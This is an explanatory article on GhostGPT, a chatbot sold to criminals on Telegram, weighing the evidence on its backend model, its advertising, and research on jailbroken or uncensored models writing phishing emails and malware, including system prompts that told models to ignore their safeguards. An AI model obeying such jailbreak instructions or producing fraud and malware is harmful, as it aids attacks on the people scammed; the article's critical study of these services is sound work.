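# GhostGPT: an uncensored chatbot sold to criminals on Telegram

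## What GhostGPT was and how it was sold

GhostGPT was a chatbot that an unidentified seller offered to criminals on the messaging app Telegram from November 2024. The seller called it "uncensored", meaning that it would answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse, such as those for malicious software or fraudulent emails. It followed several similar products, of which WormGPT (2023) is the best known. Almost everything on record about it comes from *How GhostGPT Empowers Cybercriminals with Uncensored AI* (2025), a blog post by the email security company Abnormal Security, and from what one of the company's researchers told a reporter that same week.

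### Background

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. A model that can draft a payment reminder to a customer can just as easily draft a fake one, so the companies behind these chatbots add safeguards. During training, they teach the model to decline certain requests. Separate filters may also check what users type and what the model writes back. Abnormal AI's *How GhostGPT Empowers Cybercriminals with Uncensored AI* (2025), a longer version of the post now on the company's website, lists content filters, ethical frameworks and strict limits on help with illegal activity as safeguards. A mainstream chatbot should therefore refuse a request for working ransomware.

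A jailbreak is an input, usually text entered along with the real question, that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards are meant to block. Another way around the safeguards is to use an open-weight model (many security writers say "open-source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People who run such a model on their own machine can leave out the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

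An uncensored chatbot here means one that someone sells or shares on the promise that it will not refuse harmful requests. Instead of building a model, sellers often use a wrapper, a thin program that passes a user's messages to someone else's model and returns the replies under its own name. Abnormal thought GhostGPT was probably a wrapper but never established which model produced the answers.

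Users accessed GhostGPT through a Telegram bot. Telegram's introduction for developers, *Bots*, defines bots as small applications that run entirely within the Telegram app. Using a bot of this sort is like chatting with a contact. The user types a message, a program run by the bot's owner receives it, and the answer appears in the same chat. Telegram doesn't charge developers or users for this, and the seller of a wrapper doesn't need a separate website or app.

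The coverage repeatedly mentions two kinds of fraud, phishing and business email compromise (BEC). In phishing, an attacker sends messages that imitate a trusted company or person so that the recipient gives up a password, pays money or opens a harmful file. In BEC, an attacker poses by email as a colleague, executive or supplier to obtain money or data. A BEC attack may need only a believable email and no malicious software, which makes it an obvious use for a program that writes well.

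### Discovery and press coverage

Abnormal's researchers first saw GhostGPT for sale on a Telegram channel in mid-November 2024. The seller was also advertising on cybercrime forums. The company's post does not include the date, which comes from Vijayan's *For $50, Cyberattackers Can Use GhostGPT to Write Malicious Code*, a January 2025 article for the security news site Dark Reading. Vijayan had spoken to an Abnormal researcher who asked not to be named.

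In its post of 23 January 2025, Abnormal described the advertisement, guessed at the technology and reported one test, in which the bot wrote a phishing email impersonating the e-signature company Docusign. The technology site TechRepublic ran a story the same day, Cyber Daily followed on the 24th, and other security outlets covered the bot that week. Much of this coverage restates the post. Security Boulevard's *GhostGPT* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine's *New GhostGPT AI Chatbot Facilitates Malware Creation and Phishing*, for example, both attribute their descriptions of the bot to Abnormal's researchers.

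In Vijayan's Dark Reading article, the unnamed researcher supplied the prices and described how the seller had started to withdraw from public view. Neither detail is in Abnormal's post. Other outlets then repeated these details. Techzine's *GhostGPT* is largely a summary of the Dark Reading article, and ITPro's *Hackers are using a new AI chatbot to wage cyber attacks* credits Dark Reading for the prices. The $50 figure therefore rests on one person's word, even though it appears in all three articles.

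Abnormal had a commercial reason to present GhostGPT as a serious threat. Its post ends by promoting the company's own product, telling readers that AI-powered security is "the only effective way" to detect and block emails of this kind and inviting them to book a demonstration. This calls for some caution about the post's larger claims about how popular GhostGPT was and how much it helped attackers, though it is no reason to doubt that Abnormal's researchers saw the advertisement or used the bot.

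The evidence that GhostGPT was popular is weak. Abnormal cited "thousands of views" on online forums, which it took as a sign of growing criminal interest in AI tools. But those views include curious readers, rival sellers and security researchers, and Abnormal gave no figure for buyers. Jackson (2025), in the TechRepublic story *GhostGPT*, went further and took the views as a sign that the bot was proving useful, which a view count cannot show.

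*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) analysed 97,895 AI-related discussion threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. Until late 2024, developers advertised chatbots supposedly customised for crime on most of the major forums, but discussion of these products had been falling since early that year. Much of it consisted of requests for free access. This suggests that GhostGPT came to market near the end of a wave of similar products. However, forum data would not capture sales in private chats, so the study cannot show how well any one bot sold.

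### The advertisement

The seller's main advertisement was a graphic with a hooded figure in the background. Cyber Daily's *Introducing GhostGPT* (2025) lists its four selling points: uncensored answers, very fast processing, no record-keeping and ease of use. The seller described the ease of use with the line "Purchase and start using it right within Telegram."

Another criminal chatbot was advertised with similar promises before GhostGPT. Hughes and colleagues, who withhold its name, reproduce an advertisement from early 2023 in which its developer promised fast replies, a focus on privacy and freedom to use the tool for illegal work. Jackson suggests that one practical reason to advertise speed is that ransomware attackers have to move quickly once they are inside a network. Quick replies are also a selling point of chatbots in general.

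Buyers had no way to check the seller's privacy promise. SC Media's *GhostGPT offers AI coding, phishing assistance for cybercriminals* quotes the seller's advertisement of a "strict no-logs policy", and according to ITPro, the seller added that "protecting our users' privacy is our top priority". Abnormal reported the no-logs policy only as a claim by the creators. Whoever runs a Telegram bot receives every message that users send to it and can keep those messages. If GhostGPT was a wrapper around a company's model, that company also received the requests, and the seller had no control over what it stored.

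The seller also described the bot as "a valuable tool for cybersecurity and various other applications", ITPro reports. Abnormal did not believe this, because the seller offered the bot on cybercrime forums and the bot had a "focus on BEC scams". It dismissed the wording as a weak attempt to escape legal responsibility.

The first reason is stronger. A chatbot that answers questions about attacks can have honest users, such as penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and find weak points. Hughes and colleagues mention WhiteRabbitNeo, an AI product for penetration testing that forum members also ask for. So the word "cybersecurity" is not absurd, but a seller who wanted professional testers as customers would be unlikely to look for them on criminal forums.

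The second reason is harder to check. Abnormal wrote that the seller marketed GhostGPT for coding, malware creation and exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of flaws in other software), and added that it "can also be used" for BEC emails. This leaves unclear whether the seller advertised BEC or Abnormal itself thought the bot could be used for it. The lines that ITPro, Cyber Daily and SC Media quote from the advertisement concern speed, privacy, convenience and cybersecurity. All three rely on Abnormal's description for the criminal uses.

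### Prices and what the buyer paid for

According to the researcher who spoke to Dark Reading, the seller charged $50 for a week, $150 for a month and $300 for three months. The monthly price works out to about $35 a week and the three-month price to about $23 a week, less than half the one-week price. Abnormal calls the bot "relatively affordable" in the longer version of its post but doesn't give a price. Jackson writes that sellers of such chatbots tend to charge hundreds to thousands of dollars a month, which would put GhostGPT at the cheap end.

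Buyers were paying mostly for convenience, according to Abnormal. The company stresses that they had "no need to jailbreak ChatGPT or set up an open-source model" and could start at once. Jackson adds that, because the bot ran inside Telegram, customers did not have to download any suspicious software. Abnormal's post does not mention a new kind of model or any abilities that other models lacked.

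If GhostGPT ran on a jailbroken commercial model, a subscriber was in effect paying someone else to find a new jailbreak each time one failed. Finding one could be quick. SC Media cites a 2024 report by the company Pillar Security, which found that about one jailbreak attempt in five succeeded and that an attempt took 42 seconds on average. At that rate, a patient person could avoid paying $50, but only until the jailbreak stopped working. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members became widely frustrated with jailbreaks after late 2024, as new methods grew harder to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week.

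Running an open-weight model avoids that problem, since a downloaded copy does not change and a jailbreak that works on it keeps working. But Hughes and colleagues report that the models people could run offline were generally of far lower quality than the mainstream ones, were slower, and needed substantial computing resources. Someone without a powerful computer, or without the patience to set up a model, could reasonably prefer to rent. But if the seller was running an open-weight model behind the bot, the buyer was renting the same weaker model and avoiding only the setup.

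Abnormal says that GhostGPT "lowers the barrier to entry" for new criminals, in the sense that subscribers didn't have to work to get a model to answer. They still had to do the rest of the job, such as choosing victims, sending the emails, getting malicious code to run and collecting the money.

### Withdrawal from public sale

By the time the press wrote about GhostGPT, the seller had deactivated many of the accounts that promoted the bot and seemed to have moved to private sales, the Abnormal researcher told Vijayan. Sales threads on several cybercrime forums had closed too. The researcher said that "we do not have definitive information about who is behind GhostGPT", and nobody appears to have identified the seller since.

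The researcher guessed that the seller had moved to private sales, but described no such sale. The researcher thought growing popularity had made the seller cautious, which is possible, since criminals who attract attention have reason to hide. Closed threads and dead accounts would look much the same if the seller had run out of customers, or had taken the buyers' money and left.

Later writers mention GhostGPT by name, but nobody appears to have published a new first-hand sighting of the bot since January 2025, whether a purchase, a test or a new advertisement. The most substantial later account is *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the market by the security company Rapid7, last updated in June 2026. It treats GhostGPT as an example of chatbots that reach their buyers through Telegram, and works from the bot's "reported selling points". The survey prints screenshots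 of websites or price lists for several other products, including FraudGPT and current services under the WormGPT name, but none for GhostGPT. It also cautions that independent verification of what the bot could do is limited.

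## Which model was behind GhostGPT

Nobody has published conclusive evidence of which model generated GhostGPT's answers. Abnormal Security wrote that the bot "likely uses a wrapper to connect to a jailbroken version of ChatGPT" or to an open-source model. The company repeats this assessment in the longer version of its post but does not explain its reasoning in either version. The researcher who spoke to Vijayan was less sure, calling it "unclear whether it is a custom LLM" (a large language model made for the purpose) or a jailbroken version of an existing model, because the seller had not said.

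Later accounts tend to omit this uncertainty, and they disagree with each other. *GhostGPT* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the bot as "developed from a jailbroken version of ChatGPT or similar models". Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* lists GhostGPT among the models that criminals developed themselves. A press release from the security company ThreatDown, *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), says that GhostGPT sends every prompt through a provider that can log it or revoke access. That would be true only if the seller was renting the model from a company, and ThreatDown gives no evidence of this.

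### Three possibilities

A wrapper around a jailbroken commercial model takes the least work to build. The seller writes a small program, opens an account with a model company and puts a jailbreak in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The program connects to the model through an API, a connection for software developers, so the seller pays for each request and doesn't need a powerful computer. Some sellers may avoid paying for requests by using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying account. Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that criminals steal and resell these keys. The model company can end such a service by closing the account or cancelling the key. It can also do so unintentionally, by retiring the model or improving its safeguards until the jailbreak fails.

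To run an open-weight model themselves, the seller needs a machine with suitable processors. Other people have already published versions that no longer refuse requests. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted 6,644 distinct models with labels such as "uncensored" in their names on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but it did not test how they behaved. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back a copy, but if the seller rents the machine, the hosting company can end the rental. Some companies also run open-weight models for paying customers through an API. If the seller uses one of these companies, that company receives the requests and can refuse service.

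The remaining possibility is that GhostGPT ran on a model trained for crime. Simonovich, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, writes in *Uncovering Nytheon AI* (2025) that training a large model from scratch can cost tens of millions of dollars. A seller charging $50 a week would have to sell 200,000 weeks of access to earn back even $10 million. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review by the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho reported seeing no genuinely homegrown criminal models on the market at the end of 2025. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the Age of AI* (2026) calls such models "vanishingly rare".

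Training an open-weight model further on malicious material is much cheaper. According to security researchers at Unit 42, WormGPT's creator claimed to have done this. The Abnormal researcher described WormGPT as "fully customized", so "custom LLM" may have meant a model retrained in this way. No supplier could withdraw such a model, but its seller would still need a machine to run it, as with any downloaded model.

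Telegram could have deleted the bot in any of these cases, though the seller could have registered another or moved the customers to a different app.

### The 2023 baseline

The most thorough evidence about what sellers do comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study from Indiana University Bloomington named after its term for malicious applications built on language models. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 that advertised such applications, for 14 services in all. Their full sample of 212 also includes 198 free projects from Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people build and share chatbots, but only the 14 services resemble GhostGPT.

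The team obtained nine of them, getting two as free samples and buying seven. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious and refused to sell. The team also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised automatic access after payment, but received nothing.

Lin and colleagues could directly identify the backend model (the one that produces the answers) for four services. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed connections to the older OpenAI models Davinci-003 and Davinci-002. BadGPT's network traffic and XXXGPT's hosting page pointed to OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

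There were only clues to the models behind DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, such as a model's name in the traffic or on the chat page. The researchers put the same malicious requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written an answer. In testing, its precision (the share of its attributions to a model that were right) and recall (the share of that model's answers it identified) were both 0.87. It attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight model. All three results matched the earlier clues, which is important support because such a classifier can only choose among the models it was trained on and will be wrong if the real model is not one of them.

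Six of the seven services with an identified backend used OpenAI models, and one used an open-weight model. The other two services the team obtained, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts, and the study names no backend for them. Among the free projects, 196 of 198 ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, though their makers chose from the models Poe and FlowGPT offered.

Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed requests to OpenAI's older Davinci models, which answered them without a jailbreak. Both services, along with DarkGPT, stopped working when OpenAI retired those models on 4 January 2024 as part of routine maintenance.

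Lin and colleagues also measured the quality of the output by giving each service 31 malicious requests, three times each. EscapeGPT's code compiled, meaning it was complete enough for a computer to run, in 67% of cases, compared with 22% for BadGPT and 5% for XXXGPT, although all three apparently ran on GPT-3.5. Much of the gap arose because XXXGPT rarely returned any code. Phishing emails varied just as widely. Every email from WolfGPT was easy to read, and two thirds got past a spam filter, while MakerGPT and XXXGPT produced no readable email. A service's price did not predict its quality. The convincing email that Abnormal got from GhostGPT is therefore weak evidence of which model was behind it, since services on the same model could differ this much.

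The services did badly on harder tasks. The team asked all nine for programs that would exploit two publicly documented flaws in a piece of call-centre software. They got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. In a separate test, 83 people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5's release. The participants saw no sender addresses or links, which often reveal a fraud in real life.

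The researchers traced 84 payments, totaling $28,325 over about eight weeks of 2023, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. That would pay for many API requests but fall far short of the cost of training a large model. The payments also don't prove that WormGPT worked, since the researchers paid for it and received nothing, and other customers complained of the same.

### How researchers traced later services

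The closest parallels to GhostGPT are two Telegram bots that used the WormGPT name. Their sellers announced them on the cybercrime site BreachForums. The first announcement came on 26 October 2024, about three weeks before Abnormal's researchers first saw GhostGPT, and the second on 25 February 2025. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) describes gaining access to both bots and questioning them.

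The February bot replied that it ran on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. It also disclosed its system prompt, which included instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards. Simonovich checked again a few days later and found that the seller had changed the prompt and tried to stop the bot from revealing it. The October bot's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as the "standard Mixtral model", a reference to an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The bot also gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design. Simonovich had "high confidence" that the bot was built on Mixtral and thought the seller had probably trained the model further.

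A chatbot can misidentify the model it runs on, and a seller can instruct it to give a false answer. A passing mention of Mixtral in a hidden instruction is better evidence than a direct answer because the seller did not write it for customers to read, but it too comes from the chatbot's own output.

If both findings are right, two bots with the same name, on the same app and within four months of each other, had different kinds of backend. Simonovich said in The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* that xAI could look for the system prompt in its customers' requests and revoke the API key, although this could become "a cat-and-mouse game". Mistral has no such control over a copy of Mixtral on someone else's machine. Neither company answered the reporter's questions.

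Researchers can learn more about the model behind a chatbot when it runs on a website. Kriminal is a paid chatbot whose seller advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". In August 2026, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reported that the code Kriminal's site sends to every visitor's browser describes Grok as the main engine for all chats. The code also lists Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, two open-weight models that Kriminal reached through a reseller called OpenRouter, and it links to the pages where the operators top up their credit with these suppliers. The site also offered Anthropic's Claude, but the code does not show how the operators got access to it. When the researchers asked the bot, it answered that it was Grok, but ThreatDown treated that answer as "suggestive, not evidence" and relied on the code.

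SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) points out that Grok's terms forbid jailbreaking and reselling its output. When the article was published, xAI had not said whether it had closed the accounts. Losing Grok would remove Kriminal's main model, but its other suppliers would each have to act separately. ThreatDown argues that this makes the service hard to shut down, because each company sees only its own part. The payment processor, for instance, sees a cryptocurrency payment but not what the customer bought.

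The best evidence of which model a chatbot uses comes from the company that runs the model. The seller of Xanthorox, another criminal chatbot, claimed to have built its model and to run it on private servers. But in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo noticed that the chatbot's system prompt contained a jailbreak, which the owner of an uncensored model should not need. The chatbot's answers suggested that it used Google's Gemini. The researchers shared their findings with Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models and later reported that it had disabled the accounts.

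Researchers have also traced one service, Nytheon AI, to open-weight models. It was a collection of chatbots on Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted. Simonovich studied its code and network traffic and found that the operators had modified freely available models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and ran them with self-hosting software, so no model company could cut them off by closing an account.

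Most of these methods would not have worked on GhostGPT. A customer of a Telegram bot gets no source code and visits no website. The customer's phone exchanges data only with Telegram, and any connection to the model is made from the seller's machine. The remaining options were to question the bot, collect enough of its answers to compare with those of known models, or ask the model companies. Abnormal had access to the bot and could have tried any of these, but it published only one phishing email from the bot and did not report trying them.

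The case for a commercial model therefore rests on what other sellers did. Sellers usually chose one in 2023, and it would suit a cheap product that customers could use at once. But the October 2024 WormGPT bot was also cheap and ready to use, and it apparently ran on Mixtral. It is reasonable to suppose that GhostGPT was a wrapper around a commercial model, though an open-weight model is almost as likely. A model built from scratch is very unlikely.

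### The no-logs promise

Any promise by GhostGPT's seller to keep no logs could cover only the seller's own machine. Every message also passed through Telegram's servers, and Telegram decided what to keep.

If the bot ran on a commercial model, the company receiving the requests would have seen only the seller's account, unless the wrapper also passed on something that identified the buyer. But a request for a fraudulent email may contain the target's name, the company to impersonate and the bank details for the payment, so investigators could learn a lot from it without knowing who typed it.

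Xanthorox also told customers in its terms that it did not store their data or share it with anyone, but it was sending their requests to Google. Sancho and colleagues expected Google to monitor such use to some extent.

If GhostGPT ran an open-weight or specially trained model on a machine the seller controlled, no model company would have been involved, and the seller's promise would have been easier to keep. Buyers would still have had to trust the seller, and if the seller rented the machine, the hosting company might also have been able to hand over its contents. ThreatDown notes that a model running on the criminal's own computer leaves no prompts for a provider to monitor, but a criminal who wants that privacy has to run the model himself instead of using a service like GhostGPT.

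## What GhostGPT was shown to do

The public record on GhostGPT contains only its advertising and one test with a phishing email. It includes no attack traced to the chatbot. Accounts of GhostGPT often fail to distinguish between what was advertised, what was tested, and what was used in a real attack.

### The Docusign test

Abnormal Security tested the bot by asking it for a phishing email posing as Docusign. The short, one-sentence request, which Jackson quotes, openly used the word "phishing". The bot wrote a template that told the recipient to click a link to review a document, according to SC Media, and left a space for a "Fake Support Number". Abnormal called the template convincing.

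The test shows that the advertised chatbot existed and worked. That was not certain, because Lin and colleagues had paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT in 2023 and received nothing. The test also shows that the bot answered at least one openly fraudulent request.

One request cannot show how reliably GhostGPT complied with such requests, and Abnormal did not say whether its researchers had asked for anything else. They also did not report giving the same request to ChatGPT or another chatbot, so readers cannot tell whether a free tool would have refused or done worse. The researchers themselves judged the email convincing, and they did not report showing it to anyone outside the company or running it through a spam filter.

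The Docusign email was also easy to write. A notice about a waiting document can go to almost anyone, whereas a BEC email has to fit one company, with the right names and a believable reason for a payment. Abnormal described BEC as the bot's focus but published no BEC email. A buyer would also have had to set up a page for the Docusign email's link and add a phone number to the template.

Nobody appears to have published any malware or exploit code from GhostGPT. A screenshot of code would not have proved that it worked, since Lin and colleagues found that much of the code from similar services did not compile.

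### Two versions of Abnormal's post

Abnormal published a shorter and a longer version of its post, both dated 23 January 2025. The shorter version lists malware and exploits among the uses that the seller marketed. The longer version starts with the marketed uses, then describes what the bot "can be used to" do. The additions include fraudulent websites and polymorphic malware, which changes its own code from copy to copy to avoid detection. A summary at the top leaves out the marketing and lists what GhostGPT "can generate".

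| Task | Abnormal, shorter version | Abnormal, longer version | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Tested | Same test | One Docusign template |
| BEC email | "Can also be used" for it | "Can generate" templates | None |
| Malware | "Marketed for" it | "Can be used to generate" basic code | None |
| Exploits | "Marketed for" them | "Can generate" code | None |
| Polymorphic malware | Not mentioned | "Can generate" it | None |
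| Fraudulent websites | Not mentioned | "Can" design them | None |

The longer version contains no new test. Jackson's article of 23 January quotes the shorter wording, which suggests that Abnormal published that version first and expanded it later without changing the date. The company may have had a basis for the additions, such as parts of the advertisement it did not reproduce, but it gives none.

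Abnormal's claims about the bot's popularity became stronger in the same way. In the longer version's summary, Abnormal treats the "thousands of views" on forums as a sign of "rapidly growing criminal demand", but in the main text of both versions it mentions only growing interest.

### How later coverage enlarged the claims

ITPro said in the headline of its January story that hackers were using the bot to wage cyber attacks, although Abnormal had reported no attack. It also stated as fact that GhostGPT "lets users" create malware, although Abnormal had said only that the bot was marketed for this use.

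*GhostGPT, the new malicious chatbot and its impact on cybersecurity*, by the security company WatchGuard, says the bot can also produce functional ransomware and fake login pages "nearly indistinguishable from real ones" and give advice on getting past security software, but it cites no test. In ITPro's *The rise of GhostGPT*, a WatchGuard analyst makes similar claims and adds that security researchers, whom the analyst does not name, "have observed" the bot giving detailed instructions for attacks. Abnormal, the only company known to have used the bot, did not report any of these abilities.

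Outlets differed on what the view count measured. SC Media interpreted it as views of advertisements on cybercrime forums. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the chatbot itself had received the views, which sounds more like people were using it. Techzine, citing the researcher who spoke to Vijayan, reported that GhostGPT seemed to have gained "a lot of traction" among criminals.

A view count includes people who never bought the bot and can count the same person many times. A subscriber count would be slightly more informative, because subscribers have chosen to follow the product, though they may not have paid for it. WormGPT 4, a chatbot that went on sale in September 2025, had 571 subscribers on its Telegram channel when Unit 42 examined it. Nobody has published a subscriber count for GhostGPT.

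### Attacks and victims

The strongest claim about real harm is in the OECD's database. The OECD calls an event an "incident" if an AI system has led to actual harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly do so. The entry classes GhostGPT as an incident on the grounds that its misuse represents "direct, ongoing harm to victims". The entry's text is AI-generated, and the page carries a notice that its contents should not be taken as the OECD's official view. The text includes no named victim, so "hazard" would fit the evidence better.

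Nobody appears to have publicly tied an attack or a victim to GhostGPT. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks happened, because a phishing email does not normally reveal which program wrote it. Investigators would probably need a suspect's phone, the seller's records or the logs of the company that ran the model to make the connection. Some buyers may well have used GhostGPT for fraud, but no published evidence supports the OECD entry's statement that they did.

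### The argument about barriers to crime

Abnormal's broadest claim is that GhostGPT let people commit crimes they lacked the skills for. This assumes that buyers could not easily have got the same output elsewhere, that the output was good enough to use, and that being unable to produce it themselves was what had held them back. So little of GhostGPT remains to examine that evidence on these points has to come from other chatbots and from experiments with AI-written phishing.

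#### Could buyers get the same output elsewhere?

Criminals could probably have used mainstream chatbots to write phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to research volunteers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write phishing emails to them. Both models were publicly available when GhostGPT came on the market. The researchers got past the safeguards by rewording their requests and trying again.

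Mainstream models still wrote such emails a year later. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) gave six leading models 40 requests each for scam messages aimed at older people. The requests fell into four categories, from blunt demands to elaborate cover stories. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories.

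Abnormal's argument is stronger for malicious code. When Sancho and colleagues tested Xanthorox, they noted that mainstream chatbots refuse to write such code, while Xanthorox wrote it on request. If GhostGPT did the same, its buyers got code that would have taken more effort to get from ChatGPT. But Abnormal published no GhostGPT output for this use.

A beginner who gives up after the first refusal might have paid for a bot that did not refuse, even if the same output was available elsewhere. That buyer would have gained convenience but no new ability.

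#### Was the output good enough to use?

Several trials have compared AI-written phishing with emails written by people. Two that included personalised emails produced different results. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and email groups at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and then randomly assigned them to four groups. They published the trial in a journal in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or group.

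For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Open-weight models running on the researchers' own machines wrote the personalised emails after searching public web pages about each person.

| Trial | Type of email | People | Clicked the link |
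|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing email | About 25 | 12% |
| | Written by human experts | About 25 | 54% |
| | Researched and written by AI | About 25 | 54% |
| | AI with human help | About 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| | Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| | Personalised, AI-written | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| | Personalised, human-written | 100 | 24.2% |

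In the smaller trial, AI matched the experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changes the rate by four percentage points, and the result doesn't prove that the AI was as skilled as the experts. The AI tool also tailored its emails to each recipient's interests, while the experts sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project. In the larger trial, a senior researcher wrote to each person individually and got more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI.

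GhostGPT's Docusign template most resembles the generic emails in the larger trial. There, the AI-written email did no better than one the researchers had adapted from the university's old training material, and the small difference could be chance. So a buyer who wanted a plain phishing email might have done as well with an existing template.

Personalised emails did much better, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Czybik and colleagues could send them only to people who had information about themselves online. When people in that group received generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the email and how much information was available. Part of the gap between 3.7% and 10.0% may therefore reflect who received the emails. On the other hand, the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used fairly small models. They expect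 a real attacker to do better.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, and the more personalised an AI-written email seemed, the less they suspected it. The longer version of Abnormal's post says GhostGPT can write "highly personalized" phishing emails but does not show one. To get such an email from a chatbot that only answers messages, a buyer would first have to collect facts about the target.

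Phishing does not need a high success rate to be worthwhile. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails, all written by mainstream chatbots, to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked a link. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, but it shows that ordinary AI-written emails can get some people to click. Spam filters may not help much. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on their emails, it flagged only 1 of 3,949. This supports Abnormal's claim that such emails often get past filters, although the filter had the same difficulty with emails written by people. GhostGPT's email was probably good enough to use, though nothing suggests it was unusually good.

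The closest evidence about GhostGPT's ability to write malicious code comes from tests of later criminal chatbots. In November 2025, Unit 42 described asking WormGPT 4 for a program that would lock the PDF files on a Windows computer. It asked KawaiiGPT, a free tool, for programs that would spread through a network and steal emails. Both tools produced code at once, and both wrote ransom notes. Unit 42 called the WormGPT 4 program "functional" but also "rudimentary", and used similar words for KawaiiGPT's programs. It called the WormGPT 4 program "fully functional" only when quoting the chatbot. The researchers did not report trying any of this code on a protected computer or comparing it with programs that criminals can already download.

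Sancho and colleagues set Xanthorox harder programming tasks and were impressed by the code, which was readable and did what they had asked. However, they had specified in detail which techniques it should use, so the test shows what the chatbot could do for someone who already understood the subject. Xanthorox could not search the internet and lacked information about fairly recent software flaws, and the researchers concluded that it fell short of its advertising. They did not test phishing because the seller threatened to close the account of anyone who tried it.

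These results make it plausible that GhostGPT could write simple malicious programs, but they are not evidence that it did, because it may have run on a different, weaker model.

#### Was writing what held buyers back?

The best evidence for Abnormal's argument comes from a laboratory experiment with 30 first-year students who had no experience of phishing or web development. In *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), all 15 students who used AI chatbots completed a mock phishing email and web page, compared with 3 of the 15 who could use the internet but not AI. The result supports the view that AI helps beginners, but it does not show that they need a criminal chatbot, because the students used mainstream tools such as ChatGPT. The exercise also did not test whether they could send the email, avoid being caught or turn a stolen password into money.

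However, Hughes and colleagues found evidence on cybercrime forums that people with few skills got little use from AI coding tools because they could already copy ready-made scripts. Those who benefited were mostly skilled already and used AI for routine programming. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the study, attributes this to the skill the tools still require.

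Hughes and colleagues also argue that programming is a fairly minor part of running a criminal business. Much of the work is administration, such as dealing with customers and getting the money out, which a chatbot that writes phishing emails does not do. Newcomers also learn from other forum members, and they value the companionship as much as the knowledge. Forum posts are better evidence about real offenders than a classroom exercise, though someone who quietly succeeded with a chatbot would have little reason to post about it.

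The argument is strongest for a fraudster who writes poor English. Such a person may already have a list of victims and a way to receive money but still send unconvincing emails. Heiding and Lermen point out that language models remove this obstacle and can keep up a long conversation with a victim, although their own trial tested only single emails in English. GhostGPT could have helped this fraudster, even if a mainstream chatbot could have too.

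Abnormal also made the more modest claim that GhostGPT would help existing attackers work faster. Czybik and colleagues' AI system produced each personalised email in about 45 seconds for less than three cents, while the senior researcher took seven minutes. At those speeds, the researcher got about two clicks per hour of work and the system about eight per hour of computer time. But their software handled thousands of addresses automatically, and Abnormal described nothing like that in GhostGPT, whose buyers typed their requests into a Telegram chat.

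## How GhostGPT compares with WormGPT, FraudGPT and later services

Sellers had been offering criminals chatbots of this kind for well over a year when GhostGPT went on sale. The two best-known earlier products, WormGPT and FraudGPT, appeared in the summer of 2023. WormGPT worked for at least some customers, but FraudGPT may never have been a working product.

### WormGPT

A seller calling himself "Last" announced WormGPT in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language hacking site, and released it there in June. Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality* takes these dates from the seller's own posts. Other accounts date WormGPT to July, when the email security company SlashNext made it famous.

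SlashNext's post, reprinted as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), describes one test. The company asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". The post ends by offering readers a demonstration of SlashNext's product. Eighteen months later, Abnormal introduced GhostGPT similarly, with one email and a sales pitch.

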